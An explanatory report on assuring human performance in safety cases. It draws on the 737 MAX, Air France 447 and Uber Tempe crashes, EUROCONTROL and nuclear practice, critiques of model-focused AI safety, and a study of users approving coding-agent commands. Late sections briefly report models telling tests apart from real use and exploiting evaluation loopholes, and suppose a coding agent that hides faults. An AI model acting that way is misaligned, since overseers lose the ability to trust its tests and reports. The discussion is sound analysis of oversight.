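Commercial pressure probably contributed to this. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the committee's five factors. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly with little retraining. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA worried that the many small differences from the older 737 might together require more training. Boeing replied that there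 was no precedent for counting them together, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would already have flown the older model, although the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX.

JATR also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and found procedures that made it hard for them to take a concern directly to the regulator. Neither finding shows that pressure led to the "major" label. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and those assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger for the decisions about training, where Boeing stood to lose a known amount of money per aircraft. Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and they assigned blame more freely than the technical investigators did.

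### How much did pilot skill and maintenance matter?

Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board*, for the Associated Press, that Boeing had said in its defence that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. There is some support for this, since the procedure worked on the flight before the Lion Air crash.

Maintenance failed too. A Lion Air mechanic fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash. A Florida company had refurbished it, and the FAA later revoked that company's repair certificate. The mechanic supplied photographs as proof that he had tested the installation, but investigators found they showed a different aircraft. The captain who survived the fault reported the airspeed and altitude alerts in the maintenance log but left out the stabilizer and the cutout switches, which the next crew most needed to know about.

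The role of the pilots' experience is harder to judge. Both Lion Air pilots and the Ethiopian captain had thousands of hours on 737s, but the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. US airlines generally require 1,500 hours of flying before they hire a pilot, while many other countries let co-pilots start with far less. A manufacturer that sells worldwide has to design for these less experienced co-pilots too.

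The investigators weighed these factors differently. The NTSB said in 2019 that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. Indonesia's final report on Lion Air listed nine contributing factors, including the assumptions about crew response, the reliance on one sensor, the badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB objected that the report contained too little about how the crew had handled the aircraft and how the airline had prepared them. The NTSB also argued that something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

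That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the safety assessment. Sensors sometimes break and mechanics sometimes fit bad ones. Manufacturers analyse such failures in advance so that an average crew on a bad day can survive them. JATR found that Boeing had relied on pilot action before trying to remove the hazard or add warnings, contrary to the company's own instructions for safe design. Better pilots might have saved both aircraft, but later crews would still have faced the same fault.

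### Air France 447

Airbus had also expected too much from a crew, years before Boeing did. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and in turbulence.

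The safety model assumed that the pilots would first keep the aircraft steady using basic skills, then recognize that the airspeed readings were unreliable and set the pitch and thrust given in the procedure. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, stalled, and hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The French investigators (the BEA) concluded in 2012 that the crew probably never understood they had only lost their airspeed readings.

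Both the design and the training contributed to this gap. The screen showed a series of failure messages, but none identified the blocked probes or pointed to the right procedure. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected it, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose. The correct action might therefore have seemed to make things worse. The pilots had also never practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure or manual flying at high altitude.

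Air France 447 is stronger evidence against the pilots than the MAX crashes are, because the aircraft would have kept flying if they had done very little. It is also stronger evidence that a written procedure doesn't guarantee that pilots will respond as it describes. The BEA recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for such failures. The recommendation had been closed by February 2019, with the response rated only "partially adequate". The NTSB cited the case later that year because it saw the same difficulty with multiple alerts in the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes.

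### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel had the job of watching the road and taking control if the automation made a mistake, but had too little to do.

Uber's automation detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path, partly because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The company relied on the driver to cover the gaps these choices left.

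The driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The autumn before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

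Uber falsely assumed that a lone driver would stay attentive for hours while almost nothing happened. Unlike Boeing, Uber could have checked its assumption every day at almost no cost. Whether such an overseer can count as a safeguard for other kinds of AI is a separate question.

### What regulators changed

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to return in November 2020. FAA (2022) identifies MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of trim it could apply as separate safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabilizer too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. Most of these changes reduce what the pilot has to do, which is more dependable than describing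 the procedure better.

Correcting the method behind the assumption has taken longer. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry warned that no method was available to estimate how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a fault, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. Other industries already had some methods of this kind.

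In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law strengthened protections for company engineers who act for the FAA, and required the agency to validate the human-factors assumptions behind a critical design feature before delegating its review. For automated cars, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require a safety self-assessment before companies test on public roads. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, instead ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes, so it gets evidence only after an assumption has failed.

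In 2024, the FAA also updated its main rule on aircraft system safety assessments, as JATR had urged. An industry working group had recommended the revision in 2001. Under the new guidance, manufacturers can still count on the crew's response when they assess a fault, so the fault's severity class may depend on how well they have tested pilots' responses.

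## How do other industries assure human performance?

After the 737 MAX crashes, US accident investigators asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots. Air traffic control, the nuclear industry and medical device makers already check similar assumptions routinely, but their checks end in different things: a list of problems to fix, a claim with evidence, a trial with real users, or a probability of error.

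### EUROCONTROL's Human Factors Case

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, launched its Human Factors Case in August 2004. The first edition, *The Human Factors Case* (EUROCONTROL, 2004), describes a document that highlights the main issues and refers to the studies of them. The second edition, *The Human Factors Case* (Mellett and Nendick, 2007), describes a management process, although the name suggests a companion to the safety case that argues people can perform the tasks safety depends on. Project teams use the process to find out how a new system will affect the people who work with it, and to fix problems while the design can still change. The guidance is voluntary.

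In the third edition, *Support Material for Human Factors Case application*, Dusire, Patterson and Drogoul (2011) define a system as people, procedures, equipment and organisation. They want the project boundary to include every part that will change. The team also has to ask which neighbouring systems influence the project, a question that would have brought the 737 MAX's sensors into the review. But a boundary drawn around the parts that will change can miss old weaknesses. If a control centre has been short of staff for years and the project leaves staffing alone, the analysis will cover the shortage only if somebody records adequate staffing as an assumption and then checks it.

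To avoid overlooking whole subjects, the team works through six categories. The questions below apply them to an alert that warns an air traffic controller when software predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other in a few minutes.

| Category | A question about the alert |
|---|---|
| Procedures, roles and responsibilities | Who has to act on the alert if two controllers share the airspace? |
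| Teams and communication | Does a controller still tell a colleague about a conflict that both can see on screen? |
| Human and system | Does the controller understand why the software predicts a conflict? |
| Working environment | Can the controller notice the alert in a busy, noisy room? |
| Organisation and staffing | Will managers give each controller more aircraft because the alert exists? |
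| Training and development | Can controllers still find conflicts themselves when the software is down? |

The last two questions are about decisions managers make later and skills that fade over years, so testing the screen in the week before launch would not answer either of them.

### The alert goes through the stages

EUROCONTROL ran a Human Factors Case on FASTI, a set of such tools, from August 2005 to April 2007. The case identified 66 issues, according to *HF Case Workshop Report* (Mellett and Nendick, 2008). The alert here is invented, but the steps come from the 2011 edition.

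The team begins by comparing today's work with the planned work. It lists everyone the alert affects, including supervisors, technicians and trainers as well as controllers, and writes down the project's assumptions. One assumption might be that the software always has the latest instruction a controller has given a pilot. The project manager and the team then decide whether they know enough to go on.

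In the next stage, controllers, designers and other specialists usually meet for two to four days and describe situations in which the alert could cause problems. A controller might point out that the alert will flag aircraft she has already moved apart if she gave the instruction by radio and the software has no record of it. After enough false alarms, she may stop reading the alerts. The group records how this would affect her performance and the wider system, and suggests remedies.

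The group then scores each issue from 1 to 5 for both severity and likelihood, and adds the two scores. This is quick, but it ranks safety problems poorly. For example, controllers might come to rely on the alert so heavily that they miss a conflict the software also missed. The group might score this 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, a total of 6. An alert box that often covers an aircraft's label might score 3 and 4, a total of 7, so the team would deal with the box first.

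In the third stage, a human factors specialist reviews the results and decides what to investigate. The methods range from reading earlier studies to running simulations with working controllers. Dusire and colleagues ask for a written plan that states the expected result, the participants and the measurements, and warn that results that arrive too late will do the project little or no good. To study the false alarms, the team could have controllers handle the same traffic with and without them and compare how quickly the controllers respond to a real conflict.

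The fourth stage turns remedies into testable requirements. "The alert shall be easy to notice" cannot be tested, because people disagree about what is easy. Dusire and colleagues give a better example, which requires technicians to complete a radar diagnosis in an average of ten minutes or less. For a safety task, though, an average can hide the failures that matter. If nine controllers respond to the alert in 10 seconds and a tenth takes 110, the average is 20 seconds. If the design allows 60 seconds to respond, that average is within the limit even though one controller in ten responds too late. The alert requirement should therefore limit the proportion of late responses.

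The fifth stage checks the other four. In the 2007 edition, an outside expert with no commercial or managerial ties to the project did this in a review. Dusire and colleagues replaced the review with continuous monitoring by the manager of the Human Factors Case and the project manager. Monitoring can catch a missing simulation before the launch date, which a final review might not. But both managers also want the project to finish, so the alert would benefit from an outside review as well as monitoring.

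### From a list of issues to an argument

A team can close every issue on its list without showing that controllers will respond in time. SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, built on EUROCONTROL's process to fill this gap. SESAR's *Final Project Report* on the assessment process describes a core set of arguments, each with the evidence needed to satisfy it. The arguments must show that people in the air and on the ground will contribute to the expected benefits, and that their new tasks stay within human abilities. These arguments are close to what safety engineers call claims.

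The arguments cover four areas, which another SESAR *Final Project Report* lists as human roles, the human and the system, teams and communication, and transition factors. Transition factors include training, staffing and whether people accept the change. For the alert, one argument might be that controllers can tell a real conflict from a false alarm in the time they have. The team starts from that argument, works out what evidence would support it, and only then chooses a simulation. If the simulation goes badly, everyone can see which argument it fails to support.

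Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which has applied to air traffic services since January 2020, defines a functional system as "a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment". A provider that wants to change its functional system must assess the human and procedural elements of the change as well as the equipment, and how they all interact with the parts that stay the same. It must also give a documented argument that the system will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. Showing that the alert's software works as specified would therefore cover only part of the required assessment.

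The definition doesn't specify how good the evidence has to be, so a provider could include controllers in its assessment and support the claim about them with just a sentence on training. Nuclear regulators have thought harder about the quality of evidence.

### Claims, control rooms and infusion pumps

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at British nuclear sites, looks for human-based safety claims in a company's safety case. For example, a case might rely on control-room staff to start a back-up pump within 30 minutes of a loss of cooling. The company has to identify such claims, usually by going through its analysis of possible faults and asking where a person could cause, prevent or correct each one.

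It then analyses the task to find out how the staff learn that cooling has stopped, which other alarms sound at the same time, what the staff have to decide, and how far somebody has to walk to reach the pump. Finally, the company supports the claim with evidence such as timed trials in a simulator, a walk-through at the plant, and records showing that enough trained people work each shift. ONR also expects designers to minimise dependence on human action, so the company has to explain why a person does this job instead of a machine. An assumption like Boeing's four seconds would have needed both a task analysis and a realistic trial to get through this process.

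The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews more of the design work at once. Its staff use a review model called NUREG-0711, whose 2012 revision divides a company's human factors programme into twelve elements. These start with lessons from existing plants, then cover task analysis, staffing, display design, procedures and training. Near the end, real crews test the whole control room by responding to simulated faults with the actual displays and procedures. The last element is monitoring human performance once the plant is running.

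The whole-room test can reveal problems that analysing claims separately may miss. For example, starting the pump in 30 minutes and isolating a leak in 20 may each be easy, but both may need the same person. The British approach has the advantage of connecting each human action to the fault it is supposed to control, so a reviewer knows what the plant loses if the trial fails. A company could do both, and a good NUREG-0711 programme partly does, because it gives special treatment to the actions that the plant's risk analysis identifies as important.

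Medical device manufacturers never meet or train many of their users. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, which are those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. One example is setting the dose on an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein. Representative users then try the finished design in realistic conditions, without help. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, so a pump used by nurses and by patients at home would need at least 30.

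A trial with 15 users can reveal common problems but can't show that rare ones are absent. If one user in 20 would enter ten times the right dose, there is only a 54% chance that anyone in the trial will do so. Even if nobody makes an error, the true error rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The FDA therefore expects the manufacturer to investigate each serious error or near miss, rather than use the trial to measure the error rate. This includes asking the participant what happened and considering whether a design change would prevent it, so even one wrong dose may lead the designers to change the keypad.

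### Putting a number on human error

Nuclear risk analysts calculate how often a sequence of failures could damage the reactor. If the sequence includes a person who fails to act, they need a probability for that failure, which they estimate using human reliability analysis. One widely used British method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the engineer Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s.

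HEART gives a nominal error probability for each of several generic kinds of task. For moving a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking, the probability is 0.003, or 3 errors in 1,000 attempts. An example would be a technician following a checklist to switch an air traffic centre to its back-up equipment, while a colleague makes some checks.

The analyst then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. HEART lists the maximum effect of each condition, which is 11 for a shortage of time to detect and correct errors, and 3 for inexperience. The analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies, between 0 and 1, and calculates a multiplier:

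multiplier = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

If the analyst judges that 0.4 of the full effect of time pressure applies, the multiplier for time pressure is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. If half the full effect of inexperience applies, the multiplier for inexperience is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The estimated probability of error is 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03, or 3 in 100.

The proportions are matters of opinion, so analysts can reach very different estimates for the same technician and the same checklist. An analyst who chose 0.2 for time pressure and 0.25 for inexperience would get 0.0135, while one who chose 0.8 and 1 would get 0.081, six times as much. The calculation can still help a designer compare remedies. Removing the time pressure cuts the estimate to a fifth, while replacing the technician with an experienced one only halves it. That ranking may hold even if 0.03 is badly wrong.

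### How accurate are the estimates?

Kirwan and colleagues reported a test of HEART and two other methods in 1997. Thirty British practitioners, ten for each method, estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real value. For an estimate of 0.03, that means a real value between 0.003 and 0.3. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a reliable action from a very unreliable one, but not to show that a plant meets a limit when the margin is small.

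Researchers later compared the predictions of about a dozen methods, including HEART, with the performance of 14 nuclear crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway. The predictions for the same action often differed widely, and no method was clearly the best. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams applied the same method, and there were still large differences between analysts. A simulator study with 14 crews can show that an action is difficult, but it can't distinguish an error probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

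Engineers who work with STAMP have a more basic objection. Analysts could at least hope to count people's mistakes when the work was reading gauges and pressing buttons. People now supervise computers, and these engineers argue that nobody can evaluate how likely an error is in that work, any more than they can for software. The software's design can itself cause the error, for instance by leaving a person unsure what mode the system is in. The design also links parts of the system that the calculation treats as independent.

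HEART's own task list gives this objection some support. Its lowest nominal error probability, 0.00002, is for responding correctly to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system that interprets the situation accurately. This value assumes that the computer is right, so an analyst who applied it to the controller's alert would miss the dangerous case, in which the computer is wrong.

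Wrongly assuming that the two failures are independent can lead to a large underestimate of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misses 1 conflict in 1,000, and that controllers without the alert miss 1 in 100. Multiplying the two gives 1 missed conflict in 100,000. But if controllers who are used to the alert scan less carefully, and miss half of the conflicts that the software misses, the result is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times worse. The controllers may perform well whenever the alert works, so ordinary operating records would not reveal the problem.

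Some errors in supervisory work can still be measured. A team could switch the alert off without warning in a simulator during heavy traffic and count how many conflicts controllers miss. That would give a real error rate for those controllers, that traffic and that fault, but not for every fault the software might have, because nobody has the full list of faults or knows how often each occurs. Kirwan's test doesn't help with the other faults either, since it depended on tasks that people had performed often enough for their error rates to be known. A safety case can reasonably use a measured rate for a specified situation, or a HEART estimate to choose between two designs, but a HEART figure for "the controller notices that the software is wrong" deserves very little weight.

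### One case or two?

EUROCONTROL has changed its position on whether human factors work belongs in the safety case. In 2007, Mellett and Nendick wrote that their process was neither a quantitative tool nor the human factors element of a safety case, although it might identify issues that a safety case could use. By 2011, Dusire and colleagues listed support for the safety case among the process's outputs. In their example, a safety specialist uses the results to argue that the project has dealt with fatigue.

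At a workshop in November 2007, organisations that used the Human Factors Case process, or something like it, disagreed about whether to keep the Human Factors Case separate from the safety case. The speaker from Maastricht, a EUROCONTROL control centre that was replacing its flight data system, advised keeping them separate, citing the need for creativity and the mandatory regulatory requirements. He presumably meant that people speak more freely about what might go wrong when their remarks don't become evidence for a regulator. But Maastricht had begun its safety case at the outset and its Human Factors Case three and a half years into the programme, and he said that the late start had reduced the benefit.

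NATS, the British air traffic provider, had put its human factors group inside its safety division. For NATS's version of the conflict-prediction tools, the group supplied evidence for the safety case and for outside regulators. It also recorded human factors requirements and risks in the same databases as the project's other requirements. This avoids some of the duplicated effort that worried one of the workshop's discussion groups. In Mellett and Nendick's record of the presentations, neither organisation offered data on whether its arrangement had reduced incidents.

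More recent European practice is closer to the British arrangement. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says in its *European HF Strategy* (2012) that human performance should be integrated into all aspects of aviation, not considered in isolation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3*, a specification for a newer set of conflict-detection tools, covers safety and performance requirements and includes the human performance assessment as Part IV. Putting the safety and human performance assessments in the same specification doesn't guarantee that either team reads the other's part.

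Separate workshops seem sensible, since job satisfaction and screen layout need attention even when no accident depends on them. But the safety case needs to include every human action that it relies on, with the evidence for each. That evidence is most likely to be missing when the most important remedy requires a major redesign and the money has run out. Dusire and colleagues say that a compromise may then be necessary, but they leave finding one to the project manager and consider it outside the Human Factors Case. The manager may have good reasons to launch the alert without the redesign. But if the safety case still claims that controllers will respond in time, its writers have to withdraw that claim or find other evidence for it before the launch.

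## What do critics say is missing when AI safety looks mainly at the model?

Aviation and nuclear regulators expect evidence about the people who work with a system, but much AI safety work concentrates on the model. Researchers train it to refuse harmful requests, attack it to find weaknesses, filter its outputs and measure its abilities. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters of this approach argue that fixing a model during training or at release reduces the risk in all its later uses, including misuse.

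Sociotechnical critics, many of whom draw on Leveson, say that looking mainly at the model leaves out much of what makes a system safe or dangerous. They make several separate arguments, some stronger than others.

### A reliable model in an unsafe system

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, starts from Leveson's premise that safety is a property of the whole system in use. A reliable component is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) points out that flying remains safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition can be very accurate and still do great harm if its owner wants to persecute a group of people.

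*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses predictive policing to explain where the system boundary should go. As an invented illustration, suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police send 60 of their 100 patrols to one of them. If every patrol makes about the same number of arrests, 60% of arrests happen there. A model trained on those arrests recommends 60 patrols again, and the next year's arrests match its forecast. An accuracy test would therefore find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how the police produce the data and use the forecasts. Dobbe would put both inside the boundary, because he wants it to include the conditions that can lead to an accident and that designers can partly control.

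He also argues that technical definitions hide such causes. The first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts contributed to in 2025, defined a system as AI models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, and safety as avoiding harmful outputs. These definitions leave no obvious place for staff training, working procedures or a ban on a particular use. The report did mention system safety, including organizational structures and human factors, but Dobbe notes that its executive summary left this out.

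Under his premise, a model's test results would support a smaller claim in an assurance argument, below a top claim about a particular use. The argument would also need a claim about what happens after the model gives a bad answer. Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, since safety goals make sense only in a context. This doesn't quite follow, because some safety cases use an inability argument, which claims that a model can't cause a certain large-scale harm. If a model can't help an expert build a weapon, even with good tools and plenty of time, the developer has less need to describe every possible user. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticizes inability arguments for starting with the model and working towards the harm, when good governance should do the reverse. This objection becomes more serious once the model has the dangerous ability, because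 the developer then has to rely on safeguards and people.

### Real failures and the "concrete problems"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an influential list of technical research problems, defined an accident as a case where the designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the problems with real cases, on the premise that researchers should check such categories against real failures.

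Critics illustrate safe exploration, the problem of learning without causing harm, with Uber's crash in Tempe and a Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Tesla's Autopilot did not detect a truck crossing the road, and the driver died. He could have overridden the system at any time, so it had the property that AI researchers call safe interruptibility. But he was not ready to act, and the NTSB found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. In a safety case, the claim that "the driver can interrupt the system" would have been true but of little use without evidence that drivers would do so in time.

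Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. An example is the cancer-treatment adviser that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built with IBM's Watson, at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the tool learned from guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but Watson did not change its recommendations on the basis of four cases. When the project ended, doctors still did not trust the tool enough to use it on real patients. This is good evidence that a substitute for real data can fail, but human oversight did work, since the doctors refused to rely on the tool.

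In the Uber case, Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared the company's poor safety culture the official cause, but the NTSB listed the company's failings only as contributing factors, as Dobbe reports elsewhere. Raji and Dobbe also chose their cases to illustrate a point, so the cases can't show how often failures have such causes. The lesson for a safety case is to look for defeaters in incident records as well as in theories of how models fail.

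Their third problem is negative side effects. Netflix ran a contest to improve its recommendations, and a lawsuit accused the company of exposing subscribers' private viewing records. Raji and Dobbe see this as a conflict of interest, in which the company gained from a design choice that harmed others. Defining accidents as departures from the designer's intent can miss such harms, because the designer may know about them and accept them.

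### Who decides which harms count?

In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published a *Science* editorial titled "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises their argument: they oppose a narrowly technical approach and want researchers to study AI risks within the wider systems around the technology. At a Stanford workshop described in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), Lazar said that setting a goal such as "safety" requires deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

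A mathematical result from technical AI safety supports part of this view. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a person cares about several independent things but an optimizer's objective includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the optimizer eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for that person, because it sacrifices the things left out of the objective to improve the ones included. For example, if a video site maximizes only viewing time, nothing in that objective limits how much sleep its viewers lose.

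At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the same result to a group of people who each care about a different thing. If the optimizer ignores one person's concern, that person eventually ends up worse off than before. Audience members questioned whether real concerns are independent. For example, if tired viewers watch fewer videos, the site has some reason to protect their sleep. The result is therefore a warning about leaving people out, but it can't predict how much any particular group will lose.

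In one experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. The public's rules differed significantly from those Anthropic's researchers had written. A model trained on the public's rules performed equally well and showed less bias on one benchmark, though the differences were relatively small. Accepting only rules with broad agreement may favor majority views.

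In a safety case, the argument applies most directly to how an unacceptable loss is defined. Under the RobotCorp draft's definition, a robot could crush one worker's hand without breaching the top claim. People who work alongside the robots would probably object, and no test of the coding agent would reveal the problem. Analysts using STPA are already supposed to agree on losses with stakeholders at the start. Lazar and Nelson's question is an important reason to record who those stakeholders were.

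### What organizations knew before their disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, study the organizations behind past disasters. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Their premise is that organizations usually knew about the danger and did not act, for social, political or economic reasons. They list six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned:

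| Lesson | Earlier case | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range before the *Challenger* launch | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Harmful incentives | Business pressure at Boeing during the 737 MAX program | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers can't veto them |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which was later lost | Companies release test versions as infrastructure |
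| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts in an unsafe system | Parts of the Chernobyl reactor interacted dangerously | Developers delegate safety to filters and guard models |
| Passing responsibility down | Uber's safety driver | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is the most useful example for safety cases. A stress test by the bank's risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and then a run by its depositors destroyed it. A reviewer who saw only the revised model could have missed the warning. An AI developer could likewise change the assumptions in a safety case until the case reaches an acceptable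 conclusion, so reviewers need the earlier versions and the reasons for each change.

Kroll and colleagues also want organizations to decide in advance what will happen if a result is bad. Some technology companies do this for reliability with an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail. When a service exceeds the limit, engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually override them, but doing so has serious consequences within the company, and they have to hold a review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues doubt that appointing an official critic achieves as much. In experiments, devil's advocates had little effect when the other participants knew the advocates were playing a role. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

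The list's main weakness is that it comes from disasters. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions exist widely in the technology sector, so many organizations must have them without suffering a catastrophe. To learn how much each condition raises the risk, researchers would need to compare organizations that had disasters with similar ones that didn't. Until then, the list is better for finding questions to ask a developer than for estimating the chance of an accident.

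### What the model still has to show

The critics accept that evidence about the model is necessary, but they object to treating it as sufficient. Kroll and colleagues say that evidence of robustness and benchmark performance is necessary, and Dobbe accepts that changes to models, filters and interfaces may help with various risks.

Some hazards also start in the model. If a coding agent tends to hide faults in its work, the company can add reviewers, but training an agent without that tendency would be better. In system safety, Leveson likewise prefers removing a hazard to controlling it. An analyst who looks beyond the model may therefore still find that the model is the best place to intervene.

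Methods developed for valves and aircraft may not work for a component that behaves strategically. A valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This makes test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave later.

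Safety engineers have dealt with strategic behavior before, mostly in people. The staff at Walkerton invented chlorine readings, and continuous monitors would have exposed the problem regardless of what they wrote down. This example favors checks that don't depend on the model's cooperation. But engineers understand people's motives and limits better than those of a new model. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether STAMP needs changes for systems that learn from examples. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. Even if that is right, a model could behave differently during a test, which would remain a problem for the safety case.

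The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues meets some of the critics' demands. Its chapter on risk management covers institutional challenges, risk management practices and societal resilience as well as technical safeguards. It reports that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary. A published framework shows that a company has a plan, but a safety case would also need evidence that the company follows it. The report is also narrower than the first edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and is meant to complement other assessments of the broader concerns, including one by a United Nations panel.

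### Is attention to catastrophic risk misplaced?

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these questions draw attention away from real systems. They want AI safety to focus on harms happening now, particularly to marginalized communities. This claim is much stronger than the claim that model tests are insufficient, and it needs separate support.

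If model tests can't show that a benefits system treats families fairly, they also can't show that a powerful coding agent will never cause a catastrophe. Both cases need evidence about people and organizations. Carlucci and colleagues applied this reasoning when they used systems methods to study loss of control over AI. Someone could therefore accept all of Dobbe's premises and conclude that catastrophic risk deserves more work and a different approach.

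To show that the attention is misplaced, critics would have to argue that such catastrophes are very unlikely, that present harms matter more, or that work on one takes needed effort from the other. Kroll and colleagues cite research describing the AI safety community as closed to outside ideas. This supports their complaint about the community's methods but doesn't measure how much effort it diverts from present harms. The history they discuss is also a reason for caution about dismissing harms that haven't happened yet, because engineers warned NASA about the *Challenger* accident beforehand.

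Some researchers who work on technical safety accept that technical work alone is not enough. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that no technical field, including AI alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* focuses on technical ways to prevent catastrophic harm but accepts that they can't by themselves solve problems such as mass surveillance. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, find enough common ground to propose joint research areas. Unlike Kroll and colleagues, they want to extend existing AI safety work rather than redirect it.

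## Can users, operators and human reviewers of AI be counted as safeguards?

A safety case that relies on people as safeguards needs evidence of how well they do that job. For AI, most measurements so far come from software development, where people use AI agents most and the tools record what users approve.

### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent can run commands on its user's computer, including commands that delete files or send data elsewhere. Many agents therefore show the user a command and ask for permission before running it, which makes the user an overseer as well.

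Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission to run a command. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

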